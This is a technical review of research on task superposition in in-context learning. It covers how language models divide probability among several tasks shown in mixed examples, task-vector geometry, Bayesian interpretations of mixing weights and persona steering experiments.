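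A model could also favour digits because it makes more mistakes when it writes sums in words. For 91 + 83, this can explain very little of the preference, since wrong sums and alternative wordings together got less than 2% of the probability. Mistakes could matter more in the letter tasks, because a model receives tokens rather than letters and may be bad at finding the last letter. A low probability on these tasks could therefore mean that the model recognized the task but couldn't do it.

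### A model that never saw a mixture

Ordinary training text contains lists and tables in which several patterns alternate, so a large model might have learned from them to divide its probability among patterns. To test whether such text is necessary, Xiong and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch. It used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and about 86 million weights.

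Each input was a string of eight different characters, and each of the eight tasks was to return the character at a different position. Under the second task, for example, "kqzbmrta" gives "q". Every training prompt contained examples of one randomly chosen task, and the model had to answer correctly however many examples it had seen so far.

The researchers then mixed examples of the second and sixth tasks. With equal numbers of each, the model gave each task's answer a probability of about 50%. As they varied the proportions, the probabilities changed to match. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the ten tasks were to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 to a two-digit number. That test mixed "add 2" with "add 6".

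Training gave the model no reason to learn to divide its probability between two tasks. The eight characters were all different, so a single example identified the task, and no training prompt fitted more than one. If the model had learned to find one task that fits every example, a prompt that mixes examples of different tasks would have no solution. The division probably comes from the way the network combines information from its examples.

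That explanation is most plausible for tasks as similar as these. A model that copies the second or the sixth character could divide its attention between the two positions, but that shortcut doesn't work for "give the capital" and "capitalize the name". Each experiment also tested only one pair of tasks.

### A seven-layer construction

Could a transformer do the same with tasks that have nothing in common? Xiong and colleagues prove that it could, by describing the weights of a seven-layer network that performs K tasks in superposition. Each example has an input x, an equals sign and an answer y, and gᵢ is the function that task i computes. The network works as follows:

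1. It marks the answer in each example by finding the token that follows an equals sign.
2. For every task, it computes the answer gᵢ(x) that the task would give and subtracts the answer that actually appears.
3. It turns the total size of the difference, z, into an indicator, ReLU(1 − Cz), where C is a large constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indicator is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they clearly differ.
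4. An attention head averages the indicator over all the examples. The result, pᵢ, is the share of examples that fit task i.
5. It performs every task on the query, weights each result according to pᵢ, and adds up the results.

For the 91 + 83 prompt, 20 of the 80 examples fit each task, so every pᵢ is 0.25.

In this network, each task has its own attention head in every layer and its own block of numbers in the activation. The tasks run in parallel without interfering, so the network shows task superposition without feature superposition. However, the activation has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

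The weights in the last step are only roughly equal to the shares. The network uses

w = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2p))

which is exactly 0.5 when p is 0.5. A task that fits 75% of the examples gets a weight of 0.62, and one that fits none of them still gets 0.27. Xiong and colleagues note that the network could approximate the shares more closely, and they chose the simpler formula partly because the small trained models also responded along an S-shaped curve.

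The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that training would find them. The construction is also unlikely to describe Llama-3, because it requires the network to perform all of its tasks on every example, which is practical for four tasks but not for the thousands that a large language model can do.

### Between the single-task vectors

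Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B, a smaller model than the one tested on 91 + 83. They followed Hendel and colleagues' method but averaged the activation at the last equals sign over 100 prompts, each with 60 examples. They used the layer where inserting the average worked best, which was layer 14 for copying or adding two numbers and layer 19 for translating a two-digit number into French, German or Italian.

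They also extracted vectors from prompts that mixed the three tasks in different proportions, then plotted all the vectors in two dimensions. The single-task vectors formed the corners of a triangle. Vectors from prompts with examples of two tasks lay roughly on the line between those two corners, closer to the corner of the task with more examples. Vectors from prompts with equal numbers of examples of all three tasks lay near the middle of the triangle.

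The plot's axes may make this picture neater than the full space is. Llama-3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the plot shows two. The researchers chose these using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group, and discards variation that doesn't help separate them. For example, suppose two task vectors are at (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the vector from a mixed prompt is at (1, 0, 5). Along the first axis, which separates the tasks, the mixed vector is exactly halfway between them. In all three dimensions, it is five units from the line through the two task vectors.

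A better test would be to fit the mixed vector as a weighted sum of the single-task vectors in all 4,096 dimensions and report how much of the mixed vector the sum fails to capture. Wang and colleagues found that a similar fit works well for the contributions of individual examples. If examples of the same task make similar contributions, a prompt with half its examples from each of two tasks should produce a vector about halfway between the two single-task vectors. This makes the triangle plausible, although Wang and colleagues used a different model and studied function vectors.

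### Inserting a mixture

To test whether such a position affects the output, Xiong and colleagues computed convex combinations of two task vectors,

v = λv_A + (1 − λ)v_B

with λ between 0 and 1, and inserted them into queries without examples. With the vectors for "copy the first number" and "copy the second number", the query might be "37@52=". They varied λ, ran 100 queries at each value and averaged the probabilities of the two correct answers. Because the weights add up to one, these mixtures don't double what the two vectors share, as a plain sum would.

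The mixtures produced task superposition. The model divided its probability between the two copied numbers, and the split shifted with λ. Mixing the vectors for German and Italian also gave both translations some probability. Unrelated outputs received a lot of probability in that experiment, but the two correct translations were the model's top two answers in most cases. This ranking matters because an average over 100 queries could look just as evenly divided if each query produced only German or only Italian.

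Compared with prompts that contained real examples in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, inserted mixtures gave more probability to irrelevant outputs, and the output probabilities followed λ less closely.

Mixing may explain little of the first difference. Even a single task vector gives lower accuracy than examples do, so some of the stray probability would probably appear at λ = 0 and λ = 1 as well.

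The second would be expected even if all the layers after the insertion were linear. In that case, the final activation would be a mixture in the same proportions, and the difference between the logits of the two answers would change steadily with λ. Softmax turns a steady change in logits into an S-shaped change in probability. If v_A alone puts answer A ahead by 6 and v_B alone puts answer B ahead by 6, the difference is 12λ − 6, which gives these probabilities for A when we consider only the two answers:

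| λ | Difference in logits | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 95% |

By the same calculation, A would have a probability of 75% at about λ = 0.59. But prompts with 75% of their examples from one task seem to produce vectors about three quarters of the way towards that task, and probabilities much closer to 75% than this calculation predicts for those vectors. The vector at one token therefore probably doesn't determine the split between tasks alone. In an ordinary run, later layers can also attend to the examples directly, and the non-linear steps in those layers may correct the relation between λ and the probability.

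Xiong and colleagues similarly conclude that convex combinations of task vectors are sufficient to produce task superposition but don't fully explain how it arises from examples. In a more controlled setting, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the output tracks the inserted mixture across the whole range of weights.

### Do larger models keep more tasks active?

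The last experiment used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The six tasks were to repeat a two-digit number, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it and square it. Each prompt had 60 examples, in one of three mixtures: equal numbers of every task, half the examples from one task and a tenth from each of the others, or shares that alternated between 25% and 8.3%. The researchers ran 100 prompts for each mixture.

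The measure was how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most probable outputs. Larger models generally scored higher. The one exception was the 4-billion-weight model, which did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion-weight one when half the examples came from one task.

This count is a poor measure of how evenly a model divides its probability. A model that gives one answer 95% and the other five 0.9% each would get the highest possible count if no wrong answer had more than 0.9%, although most people would say it was performing one task. The count may also measure arithmetic ability. A small model that can't square 37 will not have 1,369 among its top answers, however well it has recognized the task. Testing the models on each task alone would separate arithmetic ability from the ability to perform several tasks at once.

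Xiong and colleagues also measured how closely the probabilities matched the mixture of examples, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / D(x)]

where P(x) is the model's probability for an answer and D(x) is the share of examples from the corresponding task. Over the four correct answers to 91 + 83, this comes to about 0.18, using natural logarithms. The 7- and 14-billion-weight models had small divergences, which varied little between the three mixtures. The researchers concluded that larger models match the examples better.

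The formula is awkward for this purpose because D(x) = 0 for any answer that belongs to none of the tasks. If the sum includes such answers, any probability on them makes the divergence infinite. If the sum leaves them out, a model can get a low score by giving little probability to the correct answers. With six equally common tasks, a model that gave each correct answer 5% would score −0.36, while a perfect match would score zero. Rescaling the six probabilities to add up to one would avoid both problems, but it would hide how much probability the model gave to other answers.

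There is reasonable evidence that larger Qwen-1.5 models rank more of the correct answers highly, and weaker evidence that they divide their probability more accurately. The evidence comes from one model family and one set of arithmetic tasks.

### Competing tasks in a newer model

All these language models date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies of newer models address related questions but don't repeat the experiments. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when an example happens to fit two tasks. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", each example pairs a product with its producer, so the correct answer is Dodge. But North Korea is also the country the Hwasong-6 missile comes from, and the model answered "America".

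To measure how active each task was, they used attention heads whose outputs describe the task in words. When they unembedded the output of one such head on a prompt about opposites, for example, the top words included "opposite" and "reverse". They counted a head as active on a prompt if any of its top ten words was on a list of words describing the task.

When the prompt included the misleading example, fewer heads for "name the producer" were active, and their outputs were weaker. The heads for "name the country" were more strongly active than in prompts with the same number of clear examples. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with lists of numbers. They relate this pattern to task superposition, because two tasks seem to be partly active at once.

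The comparison shows that the tasks compete inside the model, which superposition would require, but not that the model gave both "Dodge" and "America" substantial probability. It is also correlational. In a separate experiment on failed prompts, the researchers replaced the outputs of the correct task's heads with a strengthened version of their average output on successful prompts, which corrected some answers. This is good evidence that these heads influence the answer, although their contribution varies widely between tasks.

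### After the first token

Xiong and colleagues report that task superposition tends to end after the first token of an answer, when the model continues with a single task. They call this generation collapse and describe it as a limitation for practical use, but they don't measure it.

Within one answer, the active tasks must collapse to one. If a model writing out 174 starts with "cent", the only sensible continuation is "soixante-quatorze", and a model that kept all four tasks active might write "cent seventy y cuatro". The same applies to longer outputs. Yang and colleagues strengthened the attention heads associated with Python while a model was completing a JavaScript program. With weak strengthening, the model kept writing JavaScript. With moderate strengthening, it wrote Python 90% of the time, and with too much, it repeated the word "Python".

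Collapse onto a single task from one answer to the next would be harder to justify. Suppose a prompt has 20 examples of each of two tasks, and the model then answers a long series of new queries. If it always matched its probabilities to the proportions in the text so far, its own answers would count as further examples. After one answer from the first task, that task's share would be 21 out of 41, or 51%. The share would drift with further answers, but it would usually settle between about 35% and 65%. A model that stuck to one task after a single answer would not be matching the proportions, even if it had matched them perfectly on the first query.

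Li and colleagues found that usable task vectors mostly form just before each answer. This gives some reason to expect the mixture to form again at the next query, since a model could rebuild it from the original examples still in the prompt. When the mixture is inserted instead, the model has no examples to rebuild it from. In the same study, the effect of inserted vectors often faded over longer outputs, particularly when the output consisted of separate subtasks.

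Continuing several answers at once requires a different way of generating text. Xiong and colleagues mention superposed decoding, a method by Shen and colleagues that generates several streams of text in one run. It feeds the model a mixture of token embeddings instead of a single token. Researchers have also tried using such mixtures to let a model follow several lines of reasoning before selecting one.

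Ordinary models handle these mixtures badly. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) found that the transformer architecture distorts mixtures even before training, and that training makes the distortion much worse. But mixtures can fail even in a model that carries them through its layers perfectly, because softmax turns each output into new weights, which the model then takes as its next input.

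A toy version with two components shows how. Let w be the weight of the first component, and let each step replace it with

w′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(2w − 1)))

where k determines how strongly the output responds to a difference in weights. An equal mixture stays equal for any k. Starting from w = 0.55 with k = 8, the weight rises to 0.69, then 0.95, then above 0.99, so one component takes over within three steps. With k = 1 it falls to 0.525 and then 0.512, and every starting mixture ends up equal. The change between the two outcomes comes at k = 2. Neither outcome preserves the original proportions. Backour derived a threshold of this kind for language models, confirmed that the change occurs near it, and found that pretrained models are mostly on the side where one component takes over.

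Training a model for the purpose may avoid some of this. In *Reasoning in Superposition*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues trained a model to take in mixtures of token embeddings and predict several tokens at each step, which reduced reasoning tokens by about 40%. However, the model mixes possible next tokens in its reasoning, not tasks inferred from examples.

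## What the mixing weights stand for

An activation between two task vectors can make a model divide its probability between two answers, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that models mix the vectors of individual tasks internally. But a blend such as 0.6v_A + 0.4v_B could mean that the model is carrying out both tasks, that it is uncertain which one applies, or only that the blend is an average of the examples in the prompt. The last explanation requires the fewest assumptions, because a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors for single examples, and *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* originally conjectured much the same for task vectors.

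### From a blend to parallel tasks

The argument that a blend means parallel computation needs four premises:

1. On a single prompt, the activation contains a weighted sum of task vectors.
2. Only one set of weights fits that activation.
3. Later layers carry out each of the tasks on the query.
4. The output combines the tasks' answers in proportion to the weights.

The weighted sum has to hold for individual prompts because averaging over prompts can create a blend that no single prompt contains. If half the prompts gave v_A and the other half v_B, their mean would be midway between them. Researchers have fitted the sum to individual activations in small transformers, and it fits well in most layers.

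The weights are unique only if no task vector is a combination of the others with weights that add up to one. Suppose four task vectors lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The point (0, 0) is an equal blend of the first and third, but also of the second and fourth, so nobody could tell from the activation which two tasks were active. This problem is unlikely with three tasks in a large model. But a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,097 task vectors with unique weights, and a language model may be able to do more tasks than that.

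It is harder to establish whether later layers carry out every task in a blend. A neuron that responds only when a task's weight exceeds 0.7 would not respond to either task in a 60/40 blend. The best evidence that later layers do carry out every task comes from tasks with short answers. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a blend of the German and Italian vectors, the two correct translations were usually the model's top two answers, so later layers must have looked up both.

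Even if the model computes both answers, it may not combine them in the proportions of the blend.

### Averaging logits is not averaging probabilities

Suppose one task gives answer A a logit of 6 and answer B a logit of 0, and a second task does the reverse. Each task alone then gives its answer a probability of 99.8%. If every step from a 60/40 blend of the tasks to the logits were linear, the logits would be weighted averages, 3.6 for A and 2.4 for B. Softmax turns this difference of 1.2 into a probability of 0.77 for A. A faithful mixture would instead average the two tasks' probabilities, giving A a probability of 0.6 × 0.998 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.60.

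To output a probability of 0.60, the model would have to reduce the difference in logits from 1.2 to 0.40, a factor of three. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would have to reduce it from 4.8 to 2.18, a factor of 2.2. No fixed rescaling does both, so a faithful mixture needs further non-linear computation between the blend and the logits.

Averaging logits can also favour an answer that neither task prefers. Add a third answer, C, with a logit of 4 under both tasks:

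| Answer | Task A alone | Task B alone | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 0.2% | 36% | 53% |
| B | 0.2% | 88% | 11% | 35% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 53% | 12% |

For two translation tasks, C might be the untranslated English word. This effect could explain some of the probability that inserted blends give to irrelevant outputs.

Yan, Yang and Zhong prove in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that two further transformer layers are enough for a faithful mixture, under certain conditions. Their construction covers tasks in which the next token depends only on the task and the current token:

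1. The first layer has one neuron for each pair of a task k and a token a. The neuron computes ReLU(βₖ + m − 1), where βₖ is the task's weight and m is 1 if the current token is a and 0 otherwise. The result is βₖ for the right token and 0 for any other.
2. Each neuron's output multiplies its task's next-token probabilities, and the layer adds up the results. This gives the averaged probabilities.
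3. The second layer takes their logarithms. Softmax then turns −0.51 and −0.92 back into 0.60 and 0.40.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction would also be very large for a language model, since a thousand tasks and a 50,000-token vocabulary would require 50 million neurons in the first layer.

### Weights as probabilities

To find out what the weights represent, Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on data for which they could calculate the ideal weights. Each sequence came from one of three tasks, and the model had to infer which. They ran three experiments:

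- **Dice:** each task is a biased six-sided die, and the sequence is a series of rolls.
- **Regression:** each task is a set of six coefficients, and the sequence alternates between inputs and noisy outputs.
- **Markov chains:** each task is a table of probabilities for which of six symbols follows the current one.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal weights, called the posterior. Suppose someone rolls one of three equally common dice, which show a six with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After two sixes, the dice have relative weights of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when rescaled to add up to one. The best estimate of the probability of another six is then 0.78 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.53.

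Yan and colleagues define a task vector θₖ as the average activation for task k late in long sequences, minus the average over all tasks. They then test four properties:

1. **Stability:** after a long sequence, the task and the current token almost completely determine the activation.
2. **Separation:** the task and the token contribute separate vectors, which add.
3. **Interpolation:** earlier in the sequence, the task's contribution is a convex combination of the task vectors.
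4. **Posterior alignment:** the weights in that combination are close to the Bayesian posterior.

Together, these properties say that

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν

where μ is the average activation at that position, ν is the current token's vector, and each βₖ is close to the probability of task k given the sequence so far.

All four held well in the middle layers. At the end of a sequence, the task and current token explained at least 91.6% of the variation in the activations at every layer reported. In one middle layer of the Markov model, the fitted weights predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.16 for random vectors of the same length. A method that received no task labels recovered essentially the same task vectors.

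Task and token did not separate cleanly in the last two layers of the Markov model, where their interaction made up 42% and 51% of the variation that the two explained. These layers increasingly represent the next-token prediction, which depends on the combination of task and token.

Since every training sequence came from a single task, a weight of 0.78 on a die in these models represents uncertainty about which die produced all the rolls, not the share of the sequence that came from that die. This uncertainty is compatible with parallel computation, because the ideal prediction still uses the probabilities of all three dice. A model can use the weights by computing each die's prediction and weighting it accordingly.

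### Changing the weights

A model could contain these weights without using them, so Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones. At each position, they moved the activation to a chosen point in the triangle formed by the task vectors and left its component outside the triangle's plane unchanged. They then compared the output with the predictions mixed according to the new weights.

The average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The output therefore depends on the weights, though it doesn't match the target exactly.

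The effect of the intervention also depends on which direction is assigned to which task. In the Markov model, swapping two of the task vectors raised the divergence after the intervention from 0.06 to 0.14, even though the swapped vectors span the same plane.

The researchers also tested whether the model might instead select the task with the largest weight and ignore the rest, by calculating how far that task's true predictions would be from each target mixture. For Markov chains, the average divergence was 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the model's actual output. Selecting one task did well near the corners of the triangle but much worse in the middle, while the model's error stayed low throughout.

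This is good evidence that the model doesn't select a single task, but it doesn't show that the model averages probabilities instead of logits. In the example with logits of 6 and 0, averaging logits gives a divergence of 0.07 from the faithful mixture, while selecting the most likely task gives 1.73. A model that averaged logits would easily pass the same test.

Dice and Markov chains are also weak tests of this difference because their outcomes are uncertain even when the task is known. If one task gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, a 60/40 blend predicts about 0.52 whether it averages probabilities or logits. Comparing the steered output with averaged logits on tasks that each have one nearly certain answer would distinguish the two methods.

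### Tasks outside the triangle

A blend of known tasks can't represent every new one. If none of the three training dice shows a six more than 30% of the time, no convex combination of them can predict a six with a probability above 0.3. A model that has seen a new die land on six in 40 of 50 rolls needs another method. It can count:

P(six) = (number of sixes + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

This gives 41/56, or about 0.73, which is the ideal prediction if every possible die is equally likely in advance. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with the same two ideal predictors, one that averages over the training tasks and one that uses statistics of the context.

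Yan and colleagues encouraged both methods by taking 90% of training sequences from three main tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 others. Models trained with a larger pool behaved less like they were averaging over known tasks and more like they were using statistics of the context, and they did better on new tasks. In the Markov experiment, this change came mainly from having less data for each pool task. When each pool task kept the same share of the training data, the models still behaved as if they had memorized the tasks, even with 256 of them.

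Information about new tasks has to lie partly outside the triangle's plane because the plane has too few dimensions to hold it all. Three task vectors span two dimensions, while a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary independently. Yan and colleagues prove a bound on how far activations must move out of the plane when new tasks vary in many more ways than the plane has dimensions.

The models came close to a right angle, although the theorem doesn't require one. The researchers tentatively attribute this to interference. Later layers treat a position in the plane as probabilities for the known tasks, so writing information about a new die there would distort predictions for the old dice. Training would then push that information into other directions.

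Random directions in 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular even without training, so the researchers tracked the directions that mattered most for new Markov chains as training progressed. Early on, these directions overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as chance would produce, and the overlap fell to chance level as the model learned to handle new chains. This suggests that training separated these directions from the plane, although the plane still contained some information about which known tasks the new one resembled.

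Suppressing each part of the activation had selective effects. The table shows the resulting increase in prediction error, as a percentage of the improvement that the model had gained from context:

| Experiment | Plane suppressed: main tasks | Plane suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: main tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
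| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Figures can exceed 100% because the researchers subtracted more than the whole component. Suppressing random directions outside the plane raised the error on new tasks by only 2% to 3%.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar division in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. When the training data contained few chains, the network pooled the sequence into a code for the chain, which changed how later layers responded to the current symbol. With many chains, attention located earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieved what had followed them. This supports the idea of two mechanisms, but Gibson and colleagues mostly observed them under different training conditions rather than together in one network.

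### Brackets and long memory

Yan and colleagues' four properties depend on the context having a short summary. For a known Markov chain, a model needs only the current symbol to predict the next one. The properties also held for chains that depend on up to the last ten symbols, mostly once the researchers accounted for all those symbols.

They failed when each task was a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as "(()())…", which the researchers scattered in order among random symbols. To predict the next bracket, the model has to identify the string from all the brackets so far, and no fixed number of recent symbols is enough.

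The model represented "(()" and "()(" differently, even though both leave one bracket open, so its activations encoded more than the number of unclosed brackets. That number left 58% to 84% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer, while the full sequence of brackets left only 2% to 4% unexplained. A probe could distinguish all 35 possible seven-bracket beginnings with 98.6% accuracy.

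The activation therefore never settled into a fixed task vector plus a contribution from recent tokens. Mixing weights can't be measured without a stable vector for each task to serve as a corner. Natural language also has nested structure and long-distance dependencies, so results from dice may not apply to all of it. Lists of word pairs are closer to dice, because each example provides separate evidence about one rule.

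### Weights in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks such as translation and antonyms. They modeled the activations from five of these tasks as weighted mixtures of the five task vectors. After one example, the largest weight matched the correct task about as often as chance. After four examples, it matched at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it always did, averaging about 0.95.

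Activations for artificial tasks, such as writing the input word twice, lay mostly outside the task vectors' subspace in 11 of the models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where even activations for ordinary prose had a large component in that subspace.

A second experiment used personas. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of statements that a character with one trait would make, followed by a request for another statement. They fitted the activation as a blend of vectors for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. For psychopathy statements, the weights were:

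| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

There are two reasons to doubt that the rise from 1/3 to 0.95 shows growing confidence. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the fitting method gives each persona a weight of 1/3 whatever the model does. And for most of the rise, the blend explained only a small part of how the activations differed (see the R² column).

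Mixed lists are a better test of what the weights mean. When the researchers combined psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32, the psychopathy weight rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). They present this as analogous to the intermediate weights in their small models.

However, a belief about a single persona should not respond nearly linearly to the mix of statements. Suppose each statement is twice as likely to come from its own persona as from the other. With 24 psychopathy statements and 8 science statements, the odds in favour of psychopathy are 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, so the weight should be almost exactly 1. A nearly linear response instead puts the weight about three quarters of the way from its science extreme to its psychopathy extreme.

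The weight might be the model's estimate of how often each persona speaks, or just an average of the statements' contributions. Both interpretations also fit Xiong and colleagues' mixed prompts, where the blend followed the share of examples. Giving the small dice models sequences that combine rolls from two dice would show whether their weights follow the posterior or the share of rolls from each die when the two differ.

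All this evidence from pretrained models is observational, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the weights but didn't change them to see whether the output would change too. Xiong and colleagues did insert blends into Llama-3 8B, but the output followed the weights only loosely.

### Steering as a shift in belief

The persona experiment builds on earlier work that inferred a model's beliefs from its answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples and steering vectors both change the probability that a model assigns to a concept, such as a persona. Bayes' rule is additive in log-odds, so they write

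log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

b is the model's initial log-odds for the persona, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant a sets how much steering counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the model needs only 16 examples. The same steering raises the probability of the persona from 2% to 12% with no examples, but from 50% to 88% with 64. A small change in steering can therefore have a large effect if the prompt has already brought the model close to even odds.

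Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would make a given statement, each with the answer that fitted a persona, followed by a new question for the model to answer. The five personas included psychopathy and narcissism. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at r = 0.98. The formula also accurately predicted how many examples would bring the model to even odds (r = 0.97).

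A vector that only made the model answer "yes" more often couldn't produce these results, because "no" was the right answer for half the statements. But the fit doesn't establish Bigelow and colleagues' suggestion that steering changes a prior belief. The formula adds the effects of steering and examples, so steering could equally add a fixed amount of evidence. A vector that shifts the logits towards the persona's answer would also produce an S-shaped curve, whether or not the model has an internal belief.

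The formula fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual answers. On individual answers, steering can have the opposite of its intended effect. Bigelow and colleagues studied only concepts with two values, used one type of steering vector, and found that the pattern did not hold at high steering strengths. In some models, including Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

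Their account also differs from Yan and colleagues' in how distance relates to belief. If the weights are probabilities, equal steps along the line between two task vectors change the probability by equal amounts, for example from 50% to 75% to 100%. If position represents log-odds and one step raises the probability from 50% to 75%, the next equal step raises it to 90%, and it never reaches 100%.

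Probability and log-odds are hard to distinguish at moderate probabilities, where the S-shaped curve relating them is nearly straight. When Yan and colleagues repeated their persona analysis with Bigelow and colleagues' question format, the weight correlated at 0.92 with the log-odds of the model's answers. This is compatible with either scale. Prompts that raise the probability from 95% to 99.9% would be more informative, because the log-odds more than double while the probability barely changes.

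### Between two tasks, or a third task

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different Bayesian account, in which a task is a point in a continuous space with a few dimensions and the examples gradually determine its coordinates. A position between two known tasks could then represent a third task, rather than uncertainty about which of the two applies.

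An activation halfway between the vectors for the tasks y = x and y = 3x could mean that the two tasks are equally likely, or that the rule is y = 2x. For x = 5, the model would output either 5 or 15 with equal probability in the first case, and 10 in the second. The average output is 10 in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the output distribution has two peaks or one.

The continuous account seems less natural for many word tasks, because there is no obvious task halfway between naming a country's capital and naming its continent. But some tasks vary by degree, such as rewriting a sentence more or less formally. The same blend might mean different things for different tasks.

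Tang and colleagues also provide causal evidence from a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. They gave it prompts with examples of factual relations, and corrupted versions in which the examples no longer showed a consistent relation. Copying the activations in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions from the intact run into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying the more than 4,000 remaining dimensions restored none. Inserting the component for a different relation shifted the answers towards that relation.

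This shows that a small part of the activation can carry much of the information about the task. Random subspaces and subspaces from other tasks had little effect. But replacing one relation with another only compares cases where a single relation has all the weight. Testing mixtures would require inserting intermediate points in the same subspace and checking whether the model divides its probability between the two relations' answers or gives a third answer.
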